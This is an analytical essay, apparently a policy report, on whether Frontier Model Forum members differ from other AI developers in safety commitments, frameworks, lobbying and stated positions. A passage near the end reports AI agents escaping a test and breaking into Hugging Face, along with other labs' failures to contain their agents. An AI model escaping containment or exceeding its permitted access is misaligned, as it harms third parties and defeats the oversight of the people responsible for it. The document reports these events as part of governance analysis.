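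In principle, peer review would be the easiest INPO method to copy. Safety staff from two members could spend a week at a third, watch its biology tests, and report what they would have done differently. But the host would have to show competitors an unreleased product, which a nuclear operator does not have to do. Reviewers would also need to agree on what good practice is. Operators of similar reactors can judge one another's maintenance fairly well, but in 2025 the Frontier Model Forum still called its scheme for reporting biological test results preliminary.

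The Forum's jailbreak scheme rates attacks, not companies, but it could become a common measure of how well each member's safeguards work. To rank its members, the Forum would have to score each company and give the scores to chief executives, as INPO does with its grades, as well as to the operating board.

AI developers share some of the damage from a competitor's accident. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the whole industry often suffers when companies fail to regulate themselves. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, applies this to AI and warns that an "AI Three Mile Island" would hurt every developer's reputation. But King and Lenox explain why reputation is a poor substitute for shared liability. Fishermen who empty a lake can't bring back the fish by changing public perception, but a trade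 association can restore its members' reputation that way without fixing the problem. A forum whose members fear only bad publicity has a reason to do the same.

Trout proposes a law requiring developers to buy insurance against catastrophes, designed so that a few major developers form a specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly. This would give them a financial reason to watch one another. The insurer could refuse to cover a developer that skipped outside tests, and could charge a careless one more. The arrangement would be much closer to the nuclear industry's than any forum is today, but Trout doubts that developers will set up such an insurer unless the law requires it. Insurance can also make companies less careful because somebody else pays for the harm, and Trout acknowledges that insurers have sometimes charged too little for risk to win customers. He works for an AI insurance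 company, so he has an interest in the idea, though his employer did not fund the research.

The Frontier Model Forum also has no regulator to which it could report a member. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) argues that self-regulation alone will probably be insufficient for the most capable models, but that it may help build what formal regulation later needs. A forum's inspection standards could help a future regulator even if they had not yet changed any member's conduct. For now, a review team that found a dangerous fault in a rival's model could tell that company and the other members, but would have to rely on them to act.

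## Whether forum members behave differently from other AI developers

The Frontier Model Forum publishes no inspections of its members, so outsiders have to judge their conduct largely from what the companies disclose. Members come out well ahead of other developers in two sets of scores, though a selection effect could explain much of their lead.

### How companies kept the White House pledges

The larger comparison covers companies' promises to the Biden administration. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company offers rewards to outsiders who report faults in its AI systems. They scored the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024. They counted only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December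 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum scored highest, with OpenAI at 83.3%, Anthropic at 80.0%, Google at 76.7%, Microsoft at 73.3%, and Amazon and Meta at 66.7% each. Among the ten other companies, scores ranged from 53.3% for IBM to 13.3% for Apple. Members averaged 74.4% and non-members 40.7%.

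The study's averages vary slightly from one part to another, but the discrepancies are small next to the 34-point gap between members and non-members. The figures above come from the long version, which has an appendix with a reason for each score. Its text lists Palantir, a data-analysis company, and Scale AI, which supplies training data, at 36.7% each, which would make the non-members' average 39.3%. The chart behind the stated average puts Palantir at 46.7% and Scale AI at 40%. Palantir's extra points are for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Wang and colleagues awarded them by default because, as far as they knew, Palantir does not develop frontier models. The appendix supports the chart on Palantir and the text on Scale AI, which gives an average of 40.3%. The abstract of the published conference version gives the average for all 16 companies as 52%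 instead of 53%.

A more serious problem is that companies earned points for belonging to the Forum. Wang and colleagues accepted membership as evidence for two indicators, one for sharing safety information with competitors and one for belonging to a body whose members exchange sensitive information about risks. This added 6.7 percentage points to each member's score. On the other 28 indicators, members average 72.6% and non-members 42.1%.

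Other automatic points mostly helped non-members. Seven non-members and Anthropic got full marks on four indicators about labelling AI-generated images and audio because their main models produce neither. Also excluding all indicators on labelling and model weights leaves 21, on which members average 71% and non-members 38%. The six members still take the top six places.

### Why the gap is hard to interpret

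Luck is a very poor explanation, because six companies picked at random from the 16 would fill the top six places once in 8,008 draws. But the Frontier Model Forum's entry conditions overlap with the conduct for which Wang and colleagues gave points. A company could have scored highly on the day it joined, as with the invented forum that admitted only developers already testing for 30 days.

The non-members are also a poor comparison group because several of them, such as the business software company Salesforce, hardly compete with OpenAI or Google. Wang and colleagues doubt that it makes sense to ask companies that mostly don't develop models to guard model weights. The gap between members and non-members is wider on commitments that mainly concern model developers. On red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful, members averaged 67% and non-members 17%. On educating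 workers and the public and helping with problems such as climate change, which many kinds of company could do, members averaged 50% and non-members 27%. But socialisation could also explain this pattern, because the forum works on dangerous capabilities and not on public education.

Belonging to other voluntary bodies made no visible difference to the companies' scores. All 16 had joined a consortium organised by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, and their scores ranged from 13% to 83%. Apple, in last place, appears on the Partnership on AI's list of partners, while Anthropic, in second, does not. If forums improve their members, the effect must depend on something that the Frontier Model Forum has and these larger bodies lack, such as a small membership. The Forum also differs in its entry conditions, which would produce the gap between its members and other companies without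 improving anyone.

Length of membership doesn't settle the question either. The four founders averaged 78.3%, against 66.7% for Amazon and Meta. The founders may have learned more, since by the end of 2024 they had belonged for 17 months and the other two for seven. But companies that already cared more about safety, or expected to gain more from a reputation for it, were also more likely to start a forum. Wang and colleagues scored each company only once, so their data can't show whether the founders were ahead before the forum began in July 2023.

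The same problem affects early signing. Of the companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023, only Inflection, a start-up that made a chatbot called Pi, never joined the forum. It scored 36.7%, below the 44.6% average of the companies that signed in September. This is weak evidence that the forum changes behaviour, because Microsoft hired Inflection's founders and most of its staff in March 2024, and what remained of the company turned to selling AI to businesses. Most of the company documents that earned it points date from 2023. Once it had stopped competing to build the most capable models, Inflection had little reason to publish new safety tests or to join a forum for companies that build such models.

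Wang and colleagues suggest that the early signers' business practices better matched the commitments. They acknowledge that early signers also had slightly longer to publish evidence, but think this is unlikely to matter much because both groups had more than 15 months. Their preferred explanation is a selection effect, which could equally apply to forum membership.

Yes-or-no scores also don't show how thoroughly a company keeps its promises. A year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* described large differences between members. Microsoft and Meta apparently did not test whether their models could copy themselves, a risk the commitments name. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor to self-copying. Google, Microsoft and Meta offered rewards for reports of some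 faults but excluded jailbreaks. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that even a programme with such gaps arguably complied, because the commitments' wording was so vague.

Stein-Perlman also said that OpenAI's reward programme excluded problems with its models, whereas Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI a point for including them. Without that point, OpenAI would tie with Anthropic for first place. The gap between members and non-members remains either way, but a company's score can depend on how one of its documents is read.

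### Grades for companies that build advanced models

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, makes a fairer comparison because it grades only leading developers. For the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. The grades run from A+ to F, and the scores in brackets are on a scale where an A is worth 4.

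| Company | Forum member | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | C+ (2.66) | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C (2.28) | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, through Google | C | C (2.01) | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | D | D+ (1.32) | Yes |
| Z.ai (China) | No | D | D- (0.88) | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | No | D- | D- (0.87) | No |
| xAI (United States) | No | D | F (0.65) | No |
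| DeepSeek (China) | No | D | F (0.47) | No |
| Mistral (France) | No | Not graded | F (0.33) | No |

The four members the institute graded took the top four places. A random ranking would produce this result one time in 126. The institute did not grade Amazon or Microsoft, which are also members. Six months earlier, Meta ranked below two non-members, xAI and Z.ai, although it had belonged to the Frontier Model Forum for about a year and a half (Fortune, 2025).

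Meta's progress since then is the most encouraging evidence here for the socialisation account. Meta failed in the first edition of the index, about half a year after joining, according to the online post *Future of Life Institute AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. It had a D by the winter of 2025 and a D+ by the following summer, when no other company's grade rose. A delegate who had to persuade colleagues one at a time might produce this kind of slow improvement.

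But OpenAI, a founder, fell from C+ to C over the same six months. Meta had another reason to improve, because European and Californian rules on safety frameworks were about to apply to it. The Future of Life Institute credits Meta's framework with more detail on how risks could arise, and links the fuller frameworks at several companies to the rules' approaching deadlines.

The ranking may also partly reflect willingness to cooperate with the institute. The five companies that answered its survey took the top five places. Answering counted as one of the 37 indicators and gave the experts more evidence to grade. A company that joins forums is probably also more willing to answer questionnaires about safety, regardless of what happens at the meetings. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral objected that the method does not suit how it develops its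 models, which users can download and modify.

If the Frontier Model Forum caused its members' lead, that lead should be largest in the subjects the forum works on. When the letter grades are converted to points, members lead non-members by an average of 1.9 in risk assessment, the area closest to the forum's work. But they lead by the same amount in governance and accountability, which covers company structure and whistleblower protection, and the forum has no workstream on either. This is a rough test because it compares only nine companies using letter grades, but it suggests that the forum is far from the only reason members differ from non-members.

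Military work, which is outside the forum's main programme, provides another comparison. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models. Between 2024 and 2026 they gradually reversed these bans and sought defence partnerships, as did the non-members xAI and Mistral, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic did keep limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it lost a Pentagon contract by refusing to remove them. That refusal is hard to explain by simple self-interest, but nothing suggests that it came from Anthropic's participation in the forum, whose other members also wanted defence work.

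### Whether safety frameworks grew alike and stricter

The forum's influence is more likely to show in safety frameworks, because the forum has tried directly to shape them. It has published technical reports on how to put them into practice, which Wang and colleagues note were intended partly to help companies keep voluntary commitments. One of these reports, from 2024, described existing frameworks as similar in outline. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) cites it for a list of their usual contents: methods of identifying and assessing risks, thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, promises to pause, and rules about who decides.

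The companies are much less alike in what they promise. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. They also calculated that a company matching the best framework on every criterion would score 54%, 20 points more than Anthropic.

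If forum members learned from one another, the gap between the imaginary company and the median should shrink, especially where practices are easy to copy. But the gap was largest in governance, where the imaginary company scored 75% and the median was 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, whereas methods of analysing AI risks are still being developed.

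For example, a company could make a senior executive responsible for risk, as banks do. Anthropic scored 75% for describing this role. Microsoft scored 25%, the same as two non-members, Cohere and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates. The other companies all scored zero. This reform requires no scientific breakthrough, and at least one member could have explained to the others how it works. A risk officer with real authority could delay a launch, which may be why the idea did not spread.

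These scores measure written promises, and a company may do more than it writes down. The strict standard also helps explain the low scores, since nuclear operators and airlines have had decades to develop their practices. But neither point explains why members had adopted so few of one another's better ideas.

Some frameworks have since broadened. Google DeepMind's now covers manipulation, models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, and the use of models inside the company. Anthropic's provides for third-party audits. The forum's report on third-party assessment may have contributed to this, but in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Google DeepMind and Meta to introduce audits.

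Governments probably had more to do with the additions. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer can show compliance by signing a code of practice that requires a safety framework. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. xAI, which is not in the forum, also published a fuller framework as the deadlines for these rules approached.

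The Californian fines could also weaken frameworks, because a company cannot be fined for breaking a promise that it has removed or made too vague to test. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies kept discretion over important decisions by using phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Some revisions had weakened earlier commitments without a clear explanation, so outsiders could not easily tell whether a company had learned something or merely made its rules easier to keep.

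### Promises to pause

The most important changes concerned what a developer would do if it could not make a model safe enough. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would raise the danger to the public whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards would prevent less harm. It promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, to announce any adjustment, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

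In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped a unilateral promise, in place since 2023, to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

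Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened or abandoned commitments to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute, whose reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a lasting replacement. No outside body could have held the companies to their earlier commitments. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six ways of governing AI and considers developers' voluntary commitments the weakest in design, partly because the developers designed them.

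The self-interest account explains these changes easily. A promise to pause was a small burden in 2023, when the dangerous capabilities it covered still seemed some way off. The burden grew as models improved and competitors caught up, and companies that had made the promise loosened it. They made restraint depend on what competitors do, as a company would if it were willing to comply only while it lost no market share by doing so.

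A supporter of the socialisation account could reply that Anthropic's leaders may want to prevent a catastrophe as much as ever, but may have changed their minds about whether stopping alone would help. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a pause that their main competitors would join, and both halted some training in the summer of 2026 after security incidents. Anthropic also continued to hold back a product after its old promise was gone. NDTV reported that in April 2026 the company gave its Mythos model only to a few trusted organisations because the model was so good at finding security flaws. Fear of being blamed for a wave of cyber attacks would have been another good reason to do so.

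Anthropic's argument for dropping the promise is plausible but depends on how competitors would respond. In Gan's model of three racing companies, a company that slowed down alone still made a catastrophe less likely. However, the companies in that model are equally careful. Anthropic's argument assumes that its competitors are less careful, and if so, giving up the lead could do more harm.

The forum might even have helped to spread the looser standard, since the norms that members pick up from a group need not be strict. In the ten months between OpenAI's change and Anthropic's, their staff had regular opportunities to meet. A delegate who learned that no other member would stop alone might have concluded that her own company's promise was naive. There is no public evidence of such a conversation, and competition lawyers would probably have advised against it. Anthropic could also have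 learned all it needed from OpenAI's published framework.

The retreat is therefore considerable evidence against the more hopeful version of the socialisation account, in which members come to accept burdensome restraints and keep them when competitors do not. The forum's members gave up such a restraint while still in the forum. They still remained ahead of the other developers on safety, partly because those developers had promised so little. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI had no procedure connecting a breached safety threshold to a decision about release. Anthropic's framework still received the highest grade of the nine, a B-, even after the company removed its unilateral promise to pause.

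## Whether members' stated positions moved

Companies also tell governments which rules they would accept, in dated letters, testimony and public statements. The main developers have had to respond to many of the same proposals since 2023, so outsiders can check whether the Frontier Model Forum's members have come to ask for the same things.

### What companies told legislators

Two of the Forum's founders asked for strict rules before the Forum existed. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models, and Microsoft published a similar proposal that month. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. OpenAI had belonged to the Forum for most of the two years between the hearings, but the United States had also elected a president who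 wanted less regulation.

Anthropic's requests became milder too. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the Senate in July 2023 for a testing and auditing regime for new models. In an essay that SiliconANGLE (2026) covered in January, he called transparency legislation the right place to start. After two years of meetings, both companies were asking for less than they had at the beginning.

Five proposals drew responses from several developers:

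- SB 1047, a Californian bill of 2024, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down and pay for annual outside audits, and the state could have sued them over severe harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.
- SB 53, its milder successor, became law in September 2025 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.
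- New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has similar requirements.
- Federal override would stop states from passing their own AI laws. Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban in 2025, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.
- The European Union published its code of practice for the AI Act in July 2025.

The table also includes the Senate Commerce Committee's September 2026 talks on a federal law. Most entries come from the companies' own letters and statements. The Financial Times reported the lobbying by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported the positions on the Senate talks. A dash means that this report has no clear statement in the company's own name.

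| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | Federal override (2025) | EU code (July–August 2025) | SB 53 (September 2025) | RAISE Act (December 2025) | Senate talks (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (member) | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed the ten-year ban | Signed | Endorsed | Welcomed | Sceptical |
| OpenAI (member) | Opposed | Asked for it | Signed | Did not endorse; welcomed it once it was law | Welcomed | Most supportive |
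| Google (member) | Opposed | Asked for it | Signed, with reservations | – | – | – |
| Meta (member) | Opposed | Lobbied for the ban | Refused | Called it a positive step | – | – |
| Microsoft (member) | – | Lobbied for the ban | Signed | – | – | – |
| Amazon (member) | – | Lobbied for the ban | Signed | – | – | – |
| xAI (non-member) | Elon Musk, its founder, supported it | – | Signed the safety chapter only | – | – | – |
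| Nvidia (non-member) | – | Jensen Huang opposed separate state rules | – | – | – | – |

Members have converged most on publishing what they do about safety. Five of the six signed the European code, and Meta, which did not, spoke well of SB 53. OpenAI opposed a state safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and welcomed two state safety laws in 2025. But the legislation had also changed, because SB 53 dropped SB 1047's compulsory audits and left developers to design their own safeguards. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to manage the risks while giving the government power to check their claims. A company could therefore oppose SB 1047 and accept SB 53 without changing its mind.

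Socialisation could explain why the Forum's members accept laws about safety frameworks, since the Forum has spent years working on them. But the members had also promised such frameworks at Seoul in 2024, and a law that requires them adds little burden for a company that already has one and may burden a careless competitor more. Two non-members, the French developer Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere, accepted the same sort of rule when they signed the whole European code.

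Members disagree about rules that would cost them more. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* concerns a Massachusetts proposal that would make big developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. All three companies are founders of the Forum, which has published a technical report on outside assessment. They also split over the Senate talks, which Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups thought might let the industry police itself, according to Gold and Wu.

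Statements can also leave out what a company's leaders do elsewhere. OpenAI welcomed the RAISE Act in December 2025, a month after a political committee partly funded by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began a campaign against the legislator who sponsored it. Brockman gave the money personally, so the donation isn't OpenAI's conduct, but he is one of the few people whose attitude could determine what OpenAI does.

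A company's position may also change when it hires new people. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, now works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on it, now works at OpenAI. If either company's statements about Californian law become more favourable, the reason may be that it hired people who already liked the law.

### The federal bills of December 2026

Congress had three serious bills on advanced AI by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, allow the government to block dangerous models, and leave stricter state laws in place.

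- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Officials could also limit how fast a company's models improve. Most of it would take effect only after 18 months.

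In early December, the bills were too new for the companies to have taken settled positions on them. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found it unclear how much oversight the companies would accept. Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act will reveal the most about their positions, because it would give legal force to several things executives had asked for in September and add liability, which they had not asked for.

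A company's support will be harder to interpret once refusing could harm the company. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The White House has also told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to Hashim and colleagues. A developer that endorses outside audits in January 2027 may only be endorsing a requirement it has already had to meet.

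### How companies' language changed

Researchers have also looked for changes of mind in what companies publish. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, collected 424 articles from OpenAI's website and 30 research publications, from December 2015 to July 2025. They grouped related words into 75 concepts, so that "safe", "safely" and "safety" counted as one, and used software to count each concept by year. They also read the texts that mentioned ethics to see how they used the word.

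| Word on OpenAI's website | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safety | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Alignment | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| Governance | 1 | 0 | 33 | 18 | 5 |
| Ethics | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

Mentions of safety grew sixfold in 2023, the year OpenAI helped to found the Frontier Model Forum. That was also the first full year of ChatGPT and the year of the White House commitments, and annual totals can't show whether the increase began before or after the forum's founding in July. Mentions of governance jumped that year, then fell by more than 80% while OpenAI was still a member. Ethics appeared in only 16 of the 424 articles, and the article that mentioned it most announced the appointment of an executive whose previous job title included the word.

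A more basic problem is that the counts are not adjusted for how much OpenAI published. A company that puts out twice as many articles will probably mention safety twice as often. The counts may also mix different meanings of the same word. "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, more than in any other year, but OpenAI was then working heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a policy is the rule a program uses to choose its next action. Wilfley and colleagues studied only OpenAI, so their results cannot show whether the language of other members, or of non-members, changed in the same way. They do show that OpenAI came to talk about danger in terms of safety and risk, as the Forum does. A company could adopt that vocabulary because its staff think in those terms or because the public and legislators had started asking about safety.

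In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) selected 14 texts that chief executives and other leaders published between 2017 and 2025. These leaders matter more than websites for determining what a company wants. He coded each sentence for excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. He then gave each text one score for how far such statements outweighed sceptical ones and another for how evenly the two were balanced, and read selected texts closely.

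After ChatGPT launched in late 2022, trust in technology generally increased and the executives' positions moved further apart. They often acknowledged a risk just before proposing more technology to deal with it. Some leaders' positions changed a good deal. This divergence weighs against the idea that the industry's meetings have given its leaders a common outlook, though most of these leaders don't attend the meetings. The sample is also small, with fourteen texts over eight years, and one researcher did the coding. Pérez-Urbina treats the scores as a way to find patterns, not as measures of what anyone believes.

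Submissions to government might reveal more about companies' reasons, but companies give relatively few. Tran and colleagues found that businesses gave American agencies less evidence than other commenters did in submissions of the same length. A company persuaded by another member's data would presumably want to cite it, but might not be able to if the data was shared in confidence.

### What laboratory staff say

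Researchers could ask staff directly, but they rarely have. The best baseline is a survey by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*. In April and May that year, they sent 50 statements about good practice to 92 experts at leading laboratories, universities and civil society organisations, and 51 responded. About 98% agreed that laboratories should carry out risk assessments before release, test for dangerous capabilities, commission third-party audits, restrict how people use their models and have outsiders attack the models to find faults. On average, laboratory staff agreed with the statements more than respondents from universities and civil society did.

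The Frontier Model Forum did not yet exist when Schuett and colleagues surveyed experts in 2023, so it cannot have produced their near-unanimous support for outside audits. If the forum's delegates say today that they support such audits, many of them may have done so before they joined. Schuett and colleagues chose whom to ask, however, and respondents could agree with a statement without committing to anything. Still, the experts' agreement did not lead every company to commission audits. The obstacle seems to have been somewhere between the staff and the people who set budgets and launch dates.

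Nobody appears to have asked the same people the same questions again, so the more recent evidence consists of open letters. In September 2024, more than 100 current and former staff of AI companies urged California Governor Gavin Newsom to sign SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a published statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research and that no company could easily slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing that work.

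The number of signatures doesn't show what percentage of staff agree, since nobody knows how many employees saw the statement and declined to sign. The statement's request was also more modest than the 2024 letter's. Developing the tools for a slowdown doesn't commit anyone to using them, so people could sign even if they disagreed about whether to slow down.

The names are more informative than the total. They include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, who are closer to the decisions than most delegates to the Forum. Shengjia Zhao, whom Meta made chief scientist of its superintelligence laboratory in 2025, added a comment about the risks of rapid progress. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, which is not a member of the Forum, wrote that laboratories should start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. The agreement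 among these scientists therefore extends beyond the Forum's members, as one would expect if they had formed their views through their profession.

### Twelve September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Amodei argued in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that developers should slow improvements in their models when safeguards can't keep up, and use the time for security, testing and research on making models do what people intend. He proposed that outside evaluators have permanent access to the companies, that the leading laboratories coordinate on safety standards, and that democratic and authoritarian governments cooperate too.

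Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, supported him the same day. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, put the interval at nine hours and observed that these four laboratories rarely agree. Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*.

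Mark Zuckerberg disagreed. According to the summary in Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), he thinks laboratories already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace and don't need a coordinated intervention. Huang objected more strongly. AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* reports that he told a conference in Los Angeles on 14 September that predictions of human extinction were irresponsible and had no basis in science. But he said in another interview that a laboratory that could not contain its experiments should shut down.

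Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were still active in the Forum at that time, as their staff's comments on the jailbreak scheme show. xAI and Nvidia do not appear on its list of members. Meta was almost certainly still a member, because Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) and the March 2026 summary both include it and no resignation has been reported since.

| Company | Forum member | Position on a slowdown, September 2026 | Open-weights letter, July 2026 |
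|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Called for it | Did not sign |
| OpenAI | Yes | Agreed | Did not sign |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, through Google | Agreed | Did not sign |
| Meta | Yes | Saw no need | Signed |
| xAI | No | Agreed | – |
| Nvidia | No | Objected | Signed |

Three of the four members supported a slowdown, as did one of the two non-members. This is very weak evidence of a link between membership and support, because if four supporters were drawn at random from these six companies, at least three would be members 60% of the time. Counting Cohere as a non-member that objected would lower the figure to 37%. Amazon and Microsoft, which are also members, are left out because they were not part of the exchange. If their silence counted as a lack of support, only half of the Forum's members would have supported the call.

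The last column matches companies' positions on the slowdown more closely. In July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies signed a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). Washington was then considering a ban on Chinese models, many of which are open-weight. Seven weeks later, the five companies in the table with a known position on the letter split exactly the same way over a slowdown. That would happen by chance one time in ten. This is suggestive at best, because anyone who looks through enough earlier disputes will eventually find one that fits.

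Commercial interests could explain the July split. James (2026) notes in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that none of the signers sells access to its own closed frontier model. Microsoft is a partial exception, since it sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service. Bluewin's *Nvidia and Tech Giants Form AI Security Alliance* points out that restrictions on open models could strengthen the companies that sell closed ones, while Nvidia sells more chips if many developers are building models.

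Nvidia set up a voluntary AI safety alliance later in July. Raj lists the founding members in *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir*, and only Microsoft also belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, also joined the alliance, so Musk's companies sided with Nvidia on open security tools in July and with Amodei on pace in September. Business interests predict the September positions better than membership does, but not perfectly.

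### Possible causes of the shift

Amodei, at least, changed his position on slowing down between 2023 and September 2026. He recalled that he had seen little sense in it when others proposed it in 2023, because models could not yet act coherently on their own or carry out serious deception or cyber attacks. Business Standard quotes him as calling the present situation "totally different". The four leaders already thought AI was dangerous, but the view that companies should respond by slowing down was new. Musk had warned of "civilization destruction" in 2023, and in 2025 Amodei had put the chance of a very bad outcome at one in four, as AP recalls.

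**Break-ins by AI agents.** In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei cited the attack in his essay, which *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (Day, 2026) quotes. The most straightforward explanation is that executives who had argued about hypothetical future systems updated their beliefs once they had evidence about real ones, without needing a forum. But Fladgate reports that Meta and Google also confirmed failures to contain their agents, and Meta did not call for a slowdown. Hugging Face drew a different lesson from the attack and joined Nvidia's alliance. Safeguards had prevented American closed models from helping it investigate, so it had to use a Chinese open-weight model to analyse more than 17,000 actions by the intruders.

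Some of the shift also preceded the break-in. By June, Amodei had complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was moving much faster than political institutions. Hassabis proposed a body to test models before release in a July essay, adding that it could eventually coordinate a slowdown, and Musk argued in an interview that month that competitors should review one another's models. The nine hours in September therefore look more sudden than they were, because at least two of the three leaders who answered Amodei were repeating something close to what they had already said.

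**Staff.** The title of Amodei's essay and Altman's reply both echo a phrase from the July staff statement. Altman added that people inside OpenAI had discussed the subject a lot. Jon Benton left Anthropic in late August or early September, complaining that AI companies invested too little in safety. Jacob Coxon followed a few days before the essay appeared, warning that the companies might not be able to control what they were building. Bilal Chughtai gave a similar warning after leaving Google DeepMind, but it became public on 14 September, too late to influence the essay.

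The wording is fairly good evidence that executives got the argument from their staff. It is weaker evidence of why they adopted it, since a chief executive who fears losing researchers to a rival has a practical reason to repeat the researchers' language. At Meta, a senior scientist had commented in support of the statement, but Zuckerberg took the other side. He has unusual control over Meta, so staff may have less influence there.

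**Expected regulation.** *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. The executives spoke two days later. The timing is consistent with companies offering restraint to head off a law, and so is the voluntary accord that all six companies in the table signed at the end of the month. But Zuckerberg and Huang faced the same bill and reacted differently. An essay saying that AI is improving too fast to be safe also gives legislators a reason to act, so it would be a strange choice for a company that only wanted to avoid legislation.

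Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that he thinks many of these views on safety are "very genuinely held" (*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*). He also thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable. Both need money from the stock market, and cheaper open-weight models are catching up with them. The article cites a Mozilla report that put the gap at just over four months.

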